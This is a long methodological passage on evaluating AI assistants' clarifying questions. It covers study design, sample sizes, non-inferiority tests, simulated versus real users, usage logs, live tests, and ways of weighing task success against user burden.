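| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

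Each version appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. The next four people repeat the pattern. The tasks need rotating too, or one version may always be tested on the easiest trip. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a study of 24 people that combined several such squares, so that every condition was paired equally often with every virtual character and every set of responses.

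Counterbalancing spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across the versions, but it can't remove carry-over that occurs in only one order. Evaluators should therefore also compare the versions using only each person's first task. If asking helps much more on first tasks than in the full results, carry-over is a likely reason.

### Practice, pay and waiting

People may change how they use an assistant as they get used to it. They may write fuller requests, which leaves less to ask about, or start clicking the first option to get past the questions. A single session can't show either change. Evaluators should spread the tasks over at least two days and estimate the effect of asking separately for each day. If the effect shrinks, the later estimate is the better guide to regular use. Evaluators should also report how many people in each group never came back.

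How participants are paid affects how patient they are. Each question lowers the hourly earnings of someone on a flat fee, but not of someone paid by the hour. A bonus for a good result makes participants care about the answer, but it can also make them unusually willing to work for it. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), participants received £4.20 plus up to £5 depending on the quality of the best plan they reached. Few users of a free assistant have that much reason to keep going. A flat fee, a small bonus and permission to leave as soon as the task is done probably come closest to ordinary use.

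Researchers often force people to wait so that they read the instructions. In *Is That Clear?*, people had to spend at least 20 seconds each on the task description and the response. Both groups also watched about 10 seconds of simulated searching. Sayres and colleagues asked for at least three minutes with each assistant, and the study in *ExPerT* required at least ten messages per task. These rules discourage careless work, but they also hide differences in time. If one assistant lets people finish in one minute and another in three, a three-minute minimum makes them look equal.

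The evaluator should run one clock from when the user sends the request until they accept the result, including the time spent answering questions. No step should have a minimum time. The evaluator can catch careless participants with a few attention checks instead.

### How many people to recruit

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which means that if there is no effect, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. To compare the averages of two groups, they need:

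People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread between people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In *Is That Clear?*, people who answered questions accepted more responses unchanged, with a d of 0.38. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.144, or about 109 people per group. The study had 90 per group, so its power was about 72%.

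Effects that reach significance in one study are often smaller in the next, because chance overestimates are more likely to reach significance. If the true effect is half the first study's estimate, the evaluator needs four times as many people, or about 435 per group.

For percentages, the formula uses the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

Observations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

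People named the planted fault in 38% of faulty responses without questions and 30% of those with questions. If each person sees one faulty response, the evaluator needs about 550 people per group to detect a true drop of that size (7.84 × (0.236 + 0.210) / 0.0064).

Giving each person several faulty responses reduces this number, but not in proportion. A careful person tends to be careful every time, so their second response tells the evaluator less than a response from someone new. The correlation r between responses from the same person shows how much less:

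People per group = observations needed × [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m

where m is the number of faulty responses per person. The spread of acceptance rates in *Is That Clear?* implies a correlation of roughly 0.25, although the correlation for naming faults may be different.

| Faulty responses per person | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 2 | 300 | 340 | 410 |
| 4 | 180 | 240 | 340 |
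| 8 | 120 | 190 | 310 |

At a correlation of 0.25, showing each person two faulty responses instead of one reduces the number of people needed per group by 210. Going from four to eight reduces it by only 50 and doubles the work for each remaining participant. People who repeatedly see faults will probably also start looking for them, so two to four faulty responses per person is sensible.

Letting everyone use both versions reduces the number of participants needed by far more, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores with the two versions correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.38 takes about 55 people in total instead of 218. Many researchers accept the risk of carry-over for this reason.

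### Showing that asking does no harm

The fall from 38% to 30% in *Is That Clear?* was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but that doesn't show that questions have no effect on how many faults people name. Each group had 180 faulty responses, and even if all of them were independent, a study of that size would miss a true fall of 8 points almost two times out of three. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of 2, so the result is compatible with either no harm or a lot of harm.

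A claim that asking adds no burden needs a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest increase in burden that would not matter. Asking passes if the whole 95% interval for the increase lies below the margin.

For example, people in *Is That Clear?* rated the mental demand of evaluating a response at 3.6 out of 7 with questions and 3.8 without. The interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +0.2. If the largest acceptable increase is half a point, the whole interval is within the limit, so the study gives fairly good evidence that questions don't make responses much harder to evaluate. But the rating didn't cover the work of answering the questions, so it can't show how they affect the total effort of using the assistant.

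If asking truly makes no difference, the number of people needed for 80% power is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

Suppose frustration ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. A margin of 10 points requires 98 people per group, and a margin of 5 requires 392. If asking adds 2 points of frustration, the true difference is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the required sample rises to about 1,090 per group.

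A wide margin lets the study use fewer participants, but passing the test then means little, so the evaluator has to justify the margin by how large a difference users would tolerate. Careless participants are also a greater risk here than in an ordinary test. People who click at random make the two groups look alike, which can make this test pass when it should fail, rather than just hiding an effect.

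### Planning the analysis

When each person does several tasks, the analysis has to account for the correlation between that person's results. Zou and colleagues used t-tests that treated their 241 sessions as independent. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.25, those sessions contain about as much information as 170 independent ones.

A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating each source of variation separately:

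Outcome = baseline + effect of asking + this person's usual difference + this task's usual difference + remaining variation

The model's person term accounts for participants who are slow at everything, so their slowness isn't counted as an effect of the assistant. The task term does the same for trips that everyone finds difficult. Evaluators should use at least about six tasks, because adding participants can't show whether a result holds for other kinds of trip.

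Studies of clarifying questions tend to measure many outcomes, which makes false alarms likely. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Sayres and colleagues used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Holm correction, which *Is That Clear?* used within each group of measures, is less strict. It compares the smallest of four p-values with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.008, 0.016, 0.03 and 0.2, two results pass under Holm and only one under Bonferroni.

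The correction for multiple comparisons is unnecessary if the assistant must pass every test, because one false positive isn't enough for it to pass. The risk is then failing a good assistant. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both detect real effects only 64% of the time, so each should have at least 90% power.

Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data, including the comparator, main outcomes, margins, number of participants and analysis. The plan should also state whom the evaluator will exclude. Hsu and colleagues removed 459 of 1,261 people for poor-quality responses. That may well have been right, but excluding more than a third of the sample can change the result. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* kept only people who had used its explanation feature at least once. A similar rule for clarifying questions would remove everyone who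 ignored them, making the questions look more welcome than they were.

### A sample protocol

This plan is for a company whose travel assistant currently plans weekend trips immediately, without asking questions. The company wants to know whether the assistant should ask two questions first or state two assumptions that the user can change with a click.

The evaluator randomly assigns 1,110 people to three equal groups. The first group answers two questions from the assistant before each plan. The second gets plans that open with the assistant's two assumptions, which are based on the most common preferences in a pilot study. The third, called the yoked group, gets plans that fit each person's survey answers, with no questions or stated assumptions.

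Each participant plans four trips from a set of eight, and the trips are rotated across groups and positions in the sequence. Each trip has a fixed budget, fixed dates and one other requirement, and participants otherwise follow their own tastes. Two of the four plans contain a planted fault that breaks a requirement. One participant in 200 wins a trip they planned, with any planted fault corrected.

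| When | What participants do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before | Complete a survey of travel habits and preferences | 5 |
| Session 1 | Give consent and practise with the assistant | 4 |
| | Plan two trips, with no minimum times | about 16 |
| | Rate frustration and mental demand | 1 |
| Session 2, a week later | Plan two more trips | about 16 |
| | Rate frustration, mental demand, satisfaction and trust | 2 |
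| | Mark every choice in the four plans that they would have made differently | 4 |
| | Learn about the planted faults and decide whether to withdraw their data | 2 |

People mark the unwanted choices only at the end, because marking them after each trip would teach people to check the next plan more carefully.

The main measures are the number of unwanted choices per accepted plan, the total time from request to acceptance, and the share of planted faults that remain in accepted plans. The ratings and the results for each session are secondary.

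The test on faults needs the largest sample. It requires about 330 people per group, assuming a margin of 10 percentage points, 90% power, a fault rate near 50%, and two faulty plans per person with a correlation of 0.25 between them. That is also enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in unwanted choices. Recruiting 370 per group allows for one in ten to drop out.

**Decision rule.** The company should switch to asking only if all three conditions hold when the evaluator compares the asking group with the group that sees stated assumptions:

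1. People who answer questions end up with fewer unwanted choices, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
2. The 95% interval for the added time per trip lies entirely below one minute.
3. The 95% interval for the increase in remaining faults lies entirely below 10 percentage points.

If an interval in condition 2 or 3 includes the margin, the result for that condition is inconclusive, and the company should either recruit more people or choose stated assumptions. If the asking group leaves more faults in its plans, comparing it with the yoked group helps explain why. A similar rate of missed faults in the yoked group would suggest that people check a plan less when it suits them, while a lower rate would suggest that the questions themselves are the cause.

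## What simulated users and usage logs can and cannot show

A study with a thousand participants takes weeks, and developers may change an assistant every few days. They therefore do most of their testing on simulated users, or study real users' behavior in usage logs. Both methods can expose bad questions quickly, but neither measures the user's burden well, because simulated users don't lose patience and logs don't record what people wanted.

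### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is usually a language model that has been given details hidden from the assistant. The evaluator also tells it when to disclose them, for example only when asked about them, and may give it a personality or writing style. Afterwards a judge, which may be a program or another language model, compares the conversation or its result with the hidden details.

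The main attractions of simulated users are their low price and a known right answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) paid people $10 for each conversation, which took 28 minutes on average. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of asking questions, with 500 simulated conversations for each. At $10 each, those 5,000 conversations would have cost $50,000 with people.

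### Measures beyond the final answer

OR-Clarify, a benchmark by Ge and colleagues, covers operations research, the mathematics of planning things such as deliveries and production. A request in this field can look complete but lack a rule that changes the calculation. For example, a courier company might list its addresses and vans without saying whether each van must return to the depot. Ge and colleagues split 100 complete tasks into single facts. They kept the business setting and the numbers visible, set aside any rule that the visible text already implied, and hid about half of the rest, 178 facts in all.

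The simulated user answers only the current question and never volunteers anything. The test stops before the assistant builds a mathematical model, so there is no final answer to mark. The judge instead looks at four things:

- whether the assistant's questions uncovered every important hidden fact (a vague "anything else?" earns no credit)
- how often the assistant made a silent assumption, treating an unconfirmed detail as settled
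- whether it stopped asking too early, at the right time or too late
- how many individual questions it asked

The table shows some results for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. InterOPT, the researchers' own method, keeps a list of unresolved points and bases its questions on them.

| Kind of question and method | All important facts uncovered | Silent assumptions per conversation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
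| Open, basic | 47% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open, InterOPT | 54% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open, InterOPT without its question-selection stage | 51% | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| Multiple choice, basic | 51% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice, InterOPT | 68% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

An assistant can do better on one measure and worse on another. Without its selection stage, InterOPT made fewer than half as many silent assumptions but uncovered all the important facts slightly less often. An assistant can avoid a silent assumption by listing a point as unresolved, even if it never asks about it. Recording when the assistant stops asking is also useful. With open questions, InterOPT stopped too early in 41% of conversations, so its main fault there was asking too little.

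With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT asked ten questions about tasks with fewer than two hidden facts on average. It needed about 45 more questions than the basic method for each additional task in which it uncovered everything important. Ge and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage and the number of questions, but their simulated user can't show how people would feel about it.

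*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the questions themselves. A language model writes clarifying questions for web searches, and a model prompted to act as a cooperative searcher with a hidden need answers them. A panel of model judges with varied prompts and settings then scores the questions and answers on several qualities. Varying the randomness of the model's output produced clearer and more useful questions, while first listing the possible meanings of the query produced more specific but more complex ones, a difference that a score for the final search results would not reveal.

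The panel's scores correlated highly with those of crowd workers, which supports using it to remove poor questions. The judges also agreed strongly with one another, but this is weaker evidence because language models may miss the same flaws. On several qualities the panel preferred the model's questions to ones that people had written, but the judges, like the raters of Bing questions, never had to answer the questions.

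### What a patient user hides

Simulated users normally don't tire, leave or resent a repeated question, so they answer the tenth question as carefully as the first. They also rarely misunderstand a question, partly because they have been given the relevant fact. A simulated manager of a courier company can easily answer "Is this a closed-tour problem?", but a real manager might not know that this means "Do the vans return to the depot?"

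A small chance of leaving would be enough to change the results of OR-Clarify. Suppose that users have the same chance of giving up after every question, and that those who give up get nothing. InterOPT's advantage with multiple-choice questions disappears if that chance is about 3.7%. Both methods would then succeed in about 46% of conversations, because InterOPT would lose nearly a third of its users over ten questions and the basic method would lose fewer than a tenth. (This treats every conversation as having the average number of questions.)

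Evaluators can tell a simulated user to leave, misread questions or become annoyed, but they have to decide how often. InterOPT wins if they choose 2% but loses if they choose 5%, so they need data from people to choose a realistic rate.

### Simulated users compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of real and simulated users. In it, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, and GPT-5.2 was always the customer-service agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, an old model that researchers have often used as a simulated user.

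| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29% | 1% |
| Polite | 15% | 49% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8% | 19% |

The agent succeeded in 64% of tasks with people and in up to 78% with simulated users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. These models tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, while people gave a detail or two and waited. A benchmark with such simulated users will understate the value of clarifying questions, because the assistant gets the answers without asking.

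Simulated users also gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human-like it was and on willingness to use it again. People also disagreed with the automatic check of the outcome, judging that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness of the check, but the customers couldn't see the company's database, so some of them may have missed a mistake.

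An agent's average success rate with simulated users can be close to its average with real people even when the rates for particular tasks are far too high or too low. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The same agent succeeded 45% of the time with people in the United States. On the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of people, and on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39%.

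Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. A task that succeeds 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of the "impossible" tasks may have failed by chance. Chance explains less of the gap at the 60% level.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 members. A single simulated user can't reveal such differences. The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role and kept the same agent, the agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76%, a larger difference than the ones found in many comparisons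 between two ways of asking questions.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides the best evidence for using simulated users. It contains 909 conversations between people and assistants about maths problems and documents. When the simulated users had profiles describing a person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings (1 would mean the same order). That is high enough to rule out clearly bad versions of an assistant, but not to choose between two of similar quality.

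Researchers have also trained models to imitate users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants performed substantially worse with models that Naous and colleagues had trained on real conversations. The lower scores may be more realistic, but a low score doesn't prove it. The specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested also lowered the agent's success rate, to below its rate with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow the role, and report that one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

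Better instructions may not solve the problem either. On Zhou and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale of similarity between simulated and real users, the best model scored 76, while groups of people compared with one another scored 93. In a small test, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 71 to 65 when the researchers told it how people tend to behave, because some of its habits became more human and others less so.

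Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the simulation. For clarifying questions, the smaller set should include requests that need no question, since unnecessary questions probably annoy people most.

### How much the disclosure rule matters

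Zhang and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on the simulated user's instructions. Their main experiments used a guarded user, who starts with a general request and gives details only when asked. They repeated some of the customer-service tasks with the benchmarks' original instructions, which also tell the user to reveal information gradually, but the assistants needed to ask much less. With no limit on questions, the measured demand of GPT-6 Astra's questions on the user's attention was 47% lower than with the guarded user.

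The table shows the task score, out of 100, when the assistant could ask one or two questions. "Check" is the method that compares each question with a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it.

| Assistant and limit | Guarded user, no check | Guarded user, check | Original user, no check | Original user, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one question | 58.3 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
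| GPT-6 Astra, two questions | 75.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1, one question | 36.7 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1, two questions | 39.2 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 50.0 |

With GPT-6 Astra and one question, the check raised the score by 11.7 points for the guarded user and lowered it by 2.5 points for the original one. A developer would therefore adopt the check after testing it with the guarded user, but probably reject it after testing it with the original one. With GPT-4.1 and one question, the check helped for both users.

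Each score comes from 120 conversations, so the gain of 11.7 points is 14 conversations and the loss of 2.5 points is only three. The large gain disappeared with the original user, but a loss this small doesn't show that the check does harm. The instructions had a much clearer effect, changing GPT-6 Astra's score without the check by 27.5 points, more than twice the 11.7-point gain from the check.

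Zhang and colleagues say that neither talkative nor guarded simulated users are known to be more realistic, and they recommend testing with both. Real users probably include both kinds, along with people who answer a different question from the one the assistant asked. An evaluator can be more confident in a method that wins with both kinds. If it wins with only one, the evaluator needs to find out how much real users disclose.

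### Training on simulated users and testing on people

Wu and colleagues used simulated users to train an assistant and then tested it on people. Ordinary training often scores each response on its own, which puts a clarifying question at a disadvantage because it doesn't yet solve anything. In CollabLLM, the assistant drafts a response, and a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The training program scores the whole conversation and makes responses that lead to high scores more likely:

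Score = success at the task − penalty for length + a judge's rating of interactivity

A question can therefore be credited for a better result later on. The length penalty is the only term that represents the user's effort. It treats all text alike and can't exceed 1, so beyond a certain point the penalty stops increasing as conversations get longer.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and first tested it on questions about short texts. After training, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

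They then asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. People rated documents written with the trained model 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57% gave them a top rating, compared with 39% for the original model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher. People also spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the model instructed to ask questions.

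These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 60 people, judging by the published percentages. The 18-point difference in top quality ratings has a 95% interval from about 0 to 35 points. Participants also had to complete at least eight turns, so the time savings may differ when people can stop whenever they like.

The simulation correctly predicted that the trained model would do best, but it was wrong about the time people would spend with the other two. In simulated document writing, instructions to ask questions reduced the model's text by 12%, which the researchers count as greater efficiency. With people, the two published time savings imply that the same instructions made conversations take about 6% more time, so the amount of text was evidently a poor substitute for people's time. One person complained that this assistant kept asking the same questions.

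### What a click means

Usage logs record real users instead of simulated ones, and search engines have the most data. Zamani and colleagues analysed clicks on clarifying questions that Bing displayed with a few possible answers, and compared how often people engaged with different kinds of query, question and answer. They also found that the position and presentation of the answers affected clicks, even though the panel is short and easy to read. An answer may therefore get more clicks just because it comes first.

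Even without that bias, a click is hard to interpret. Someone who types "dinosaur" and clicks "books" may have wanted books all along. Someone else may click because the results make no sense and the panel looks like it might help. In a chat, people may answer because the assistant won't continue until they do. A missing click is just as unclear, since the person may have disliked the question, overlooked it or already found the right page. In the web search study by Zou and colleagues, people clicked slightly more often on mediocre questions than on good ones.

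A clarifying question probably helped if people then open a result and stay on it, and probably didn't if they go back and reword the query. An evaluator can remove the effect of position by showing the answers in random order, but must hide the question from some users to find out whether people would have done better without it.

### Friction in real conversations

Chat logs can show how often people run into trouble that a question might have prevented. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from about two weeks of ordinary use of Claude's chat website in spring 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with a privacy-preserving tool, and the Stanford researchers received only grouped results. A language model found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations.

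| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user said too little | 18.8% | 9% |
| The user said too little and the model misread the request | 42.0% | 21% |
| The model alone, for example through limited ability or made-up facts | 38.6% | 19% |
| The user had hostile aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Incomplete requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. This suggests that assistants have many chances to ask clarifying questions, but it doesn't show that asking would have helped in each case. Some users may have preferred to see a rough answer and correct it. The figure also leaves out wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

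The friction rate would be a bad target for developers because it includes clarification loops, which are exchanges between the assistant and the user to settle what the user meant. An assistant that asks more good questions could increase friction and still help people. Shao and colleagues therefore also labelled whether friction was productive, for example because it clarified the request. When users repaired a misunderstanding themselves, by correcting the model or supplying what was missing, the friction was productive in 62% of cases.

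The accuracy of the labels is uncertain. The researchers checked each kind of label on ten conversations from another collection. The model at first agreed with them 56% of the time, so they revised its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used those same conversations to make the revisions, the final agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new ones. Privacy rules prevented them from checking the labels on the Claude conversations. The data also don't show when someone gave up and left the site, which is one of the reactions an evaluator most needs to know about.

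Simple counts from logs can mislead too. Conversations about trivial tasks averaged 6.5 turns, while those about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4. People probably put more work into tasks that matter to them, so an evaluator can't assume that a long conversation means the assistant was burdensome.

### A randomised live test

Unlike usage logs, a live test can show whether clarifying questions help users, because it randomly decides who sees them. The company should randomize by user, not by conversation, because questions in one conversation can affect how someone writes their next request. Each user's account should stay in the same group across devices, and the test should last at least four weeks so that the novelty can wear off.

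The assistant should decide in both groups whether it would ask a question, but show the question in only one. The company can then compare the groups starting from each person's first request where the assistant decided to ask. It can't use later requests to define the groups, because the first question may already have changed how people write.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
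|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Users who reach a definite result, such as a confirmed booking | The booking may be wrong |
| Abandonment | Users who leave without a result and don't return to the task within a day | People who leave after a plain answer may be satisfied |
| Skipped questions | Questions that users dismiss or ignore while continuing the task | Some users type anything to get past a question |
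| Later corrections | Changes, complaints and cancellations within a week | Users who check less also correct less |
| Return rate | Users who start a new task within four weeks | They may have no alternative |

*Is That Clear?* found that people checked less after answering questions, so a fall in corrections could mean that the assistant made fewer errors or that users noticed fewer of them. To find out which, the company should have reviewers inspect a random sample of results from both groups, with users' permission, or compare the results with records such as refunds.

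Analysing only the people who answered is a tempting mistake. Suppose 2,000 people make a request that would trigger a question, and the company shows the question to half of them. Of the 2,000, 60% are willing to answer and the rest are in a hurry.

| | Succeed without a question | Succeed with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people willing to answer | 510 (85%) | 528 (88%) |
| 400 people in a hurry | 260 (65%) | 220 (55%) |
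| All 1,000 people | 770 (77%) | 748 (75%) |

Asking the question lowered the success rate across everyone by about 2 points, even though the people who answered succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% of the group without questions. People who are willing to answer do better anyway, and the question drove away some people who were in a hurry. The company can't pick out the willing people in the group without questions, so it has to compare everyone it assigned, including those who skipped the question or left.

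Statisticians sometimes estimate a question's effect on the people who answered it by dividing the overall difference by the share who answered. That works only if the question has no effect on people who don't answer it. Here the question caused 40 of those people to fail when they would otherwise have succeeded, so the method would give an estimate that answering lowered success by almost 4 points, when it raised it by 3.

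Live tests need many users because the effects are often small. If 60% of people normally return within four weeks, detecting a fall to 59% with 80% power takes about 38,000 people in each group whose requests would trigger a question. If only one user in five makes such a request, the company has to assign about 190,000 people to each group. If it doesn't record who would have seen a question, it has to compare all users, which dilutes the one-point fall to 0.2 points and raises the number needed to about 940,000 per group.

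In both groups, the assistant should ask permission before deleting files or spending money, since those requests shouldn't be part of the experiment. The company should also decide in advance what rise in abandonment or serious errors would end the test early, because users didn't volunteer to risk problems such as a wrong booking.

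## Combining the measures into a verdict

A study produces an outcome, several measures of effort, some ratings and a rate of missed faults, and these seldom all favour the same assistant. The evaluator can report them as a table of separate measures, a curve of outcome against burden, or a single score. The same data can lead to different recommendations depending on which format the evaluator chooses.

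### A table of separate measures

Suppose 2,000 people each plan one weekend trip. Half use assistant M, which asks more questions, and half use assistant L, which asks fewer. Reviewers check every plan for faults.

| | M, asks more | L, asks less |
|---|---|---|
| First plans that are right | 90% | 80% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 60% | 40% |
| Minutes per trip spent on questions | 2.0 | 0.5 |
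| Workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 35 |

M is better on the first row and L on the other three. A table like this hides nothing, but readers have to weigh the rows themselves, and some rows make sense only together. M produces 10 faulty plans per 100 trips, and its users miss 6 of them. L produces 20, and its users miss 8. Once users have checked their plans and corrected the faults they found, 94% of M's plans and 92% of L's are right, so M's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2. (The gap in acceptance is wider here than the 13 points in *Is That Clear?*, which makes the effect easier to see.)

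At 5 minutes each, corrections add 0.2 minutes per trip for M's users and 0.6 for L's, bringing the totals to 2.2 and 1.1 minutes.

### A single score with a stated price

The simplest single score subtracts a price for each minute from the percentage of plans that are right in the end.

| | M | L |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans in the end | 94% | 92% |
| Minutes per trip, with corrections | 2.2 | 1.1 |
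| Score if a minute is worth 1 point | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Score if a minute is worth 3 points | 87.4 | 88.7 |

M wins at the lower valuation of a minute and L at the higher one. The break-even valuation is 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8 points per minute. M's users spend 110 extra minutes per 100 trips to avoid two missed faults, so M is the better choice only if a missed fault does more harm than losing 55 minutes. That is probably true of a flight on the wrong day but not of a slightly noisy room.

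An evaluator who ignored what users did with faulty plans would get a very different answer. M's first plans are right 10 points more often than L's, and its questions take 1.5 minutes longer, so the break-even would be 6.7 points per minute. Someone who values a minute at 3 points would then choose M, although L is better for them.

The break-even is also imprecise. With 1,000 trips per assistant, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference in right plans runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. Even if the minutes are exact, the break-even could be anything up to 3.9 points per minute, or L could be better whatever value is placed on a minute.

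This score leaves out workload. If people would spend half a minute to avoid the 10 extra points of workload, the gap in effort grows to 1.6 minutes and the break-even falls to 1.25. But some of the extra workload comes from the extra minutes, so counting both in full counts part of the burden twice.

### A curve of outcome against burden

M and L differ in how often they ask questions and perhaps in how well they ask them. To separate these differences, the evaluator can run each assistant with different limits on the number of questions and plot the share of right plans against minutes. Here are some invented results for M and L.

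| Version | Right plans in the end | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| L, no questions | 90% | 0.75 |
| L, usual settings | 92% | 1.1 |
| M, no questions | 88% | 0.9 |
| M, at most one question | 93% | 1.2 |
| M, usual settings | 94% | 2.2 |

M's first question adds 5 points for 0.3 minutes, while its later ones add 1 point for a minute. M with one question is best for anyone who values a minute at between 1 and 6.7 points. M with its usual settings is best for people who value a minute less than that, and L with no questions is best for people who value it more. L with its usual settings is never the best choice, which comparing only the two usual versions could not show.

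Zhang and colleagues drew curves like this for eight models and measured how many points each model gained over asking nothing, per unit of user effort. With no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points per unit, while no other model gained more than 3.3. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest score without questions but came sixth in gain per unit. A single score would therefore hide cases where a model is good at the task but poor at asking.

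Curves need more runs than tables, so an evaluator may have to draw most of the curve with simulated users.

### Letting satisfaction set the weights

Combining measures into a score requires weights, which evaluators may be reluctant to choose. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed deriving them from users' satisfaction. They started from an earlier study of two telephone systems for train times. One system confirmed what it had heard with questions such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?", and the other put its guess into the next question and let the caller object. The study found that the confirming system succeeded more often but its conversations were about twice as long, and it offered no way to decide whether success or length mattered more.

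PARADISE scores a conversation as:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success at the task, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the seconds spent waiting. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Success is corrected for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that were correct, and P(E) is the share expected to be correct by chance. If 79.5% are correct and 7.9% would be expected by chance, κ is 0.78.

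To find the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction and fits a linear regression that predicts those ratings from success and costs. In an example with 16 invented users, Walker and colleagues got a weight of 0.40 for success and 0.78 for the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. The confirming system had higher average success (0.83 compared with 0.66) but more repair turns (27 compared with 10). Its overall score was −0.44, compared with 0.44 for the other system, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

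The method takes its weights from users and lets the evaluator later predict satisfaction without another survey. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied it to a real train-timetable system, where speech recognition, task success and elapsed time explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction.

PARADISE uses user satisfaction as its standard, but users can't be dissatisfied with a fault they haven't noticed. Suppose a regression on the trip-planning data gives a weight of 0.05 for a right plan, 0.2 for minutes and 0.4 for workload. The weight for a right plan is small because users who missed a fault were almost as satisfied as users whose plan had none. If the standard deviation is 2.2 for minutes and 20 for workload, M is half a standard deviation worse on both, and L scores 0.30 higher. If M's users caught every fault, M's score would rise by only about 0.01,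 before counting the time for corrections.

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real users. Programmers used GitHub Copilot to judge whether medical-records software met privacy requirements, and they agreed with 91% to 94% of its judgements. Measured against experts on a scale from 0 to 1, however, Copilot scored only 0.38 for its verdicts and 0.20 for finding the relevant code.

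When the researchers fitted a PARADISE model, task success was not retained as a predictor of satisfaction. Satisfaction was lower when responses were long and when more turns only delivered information, and higher when the assistant took the initiative. With 21 possible predictors and only 32 conversations, this is weak evidence that success has no effect. But the gap between ratings and accuracy is large, and the researchers warn that training an assistant on their formula would make its wrong answers more convincing.

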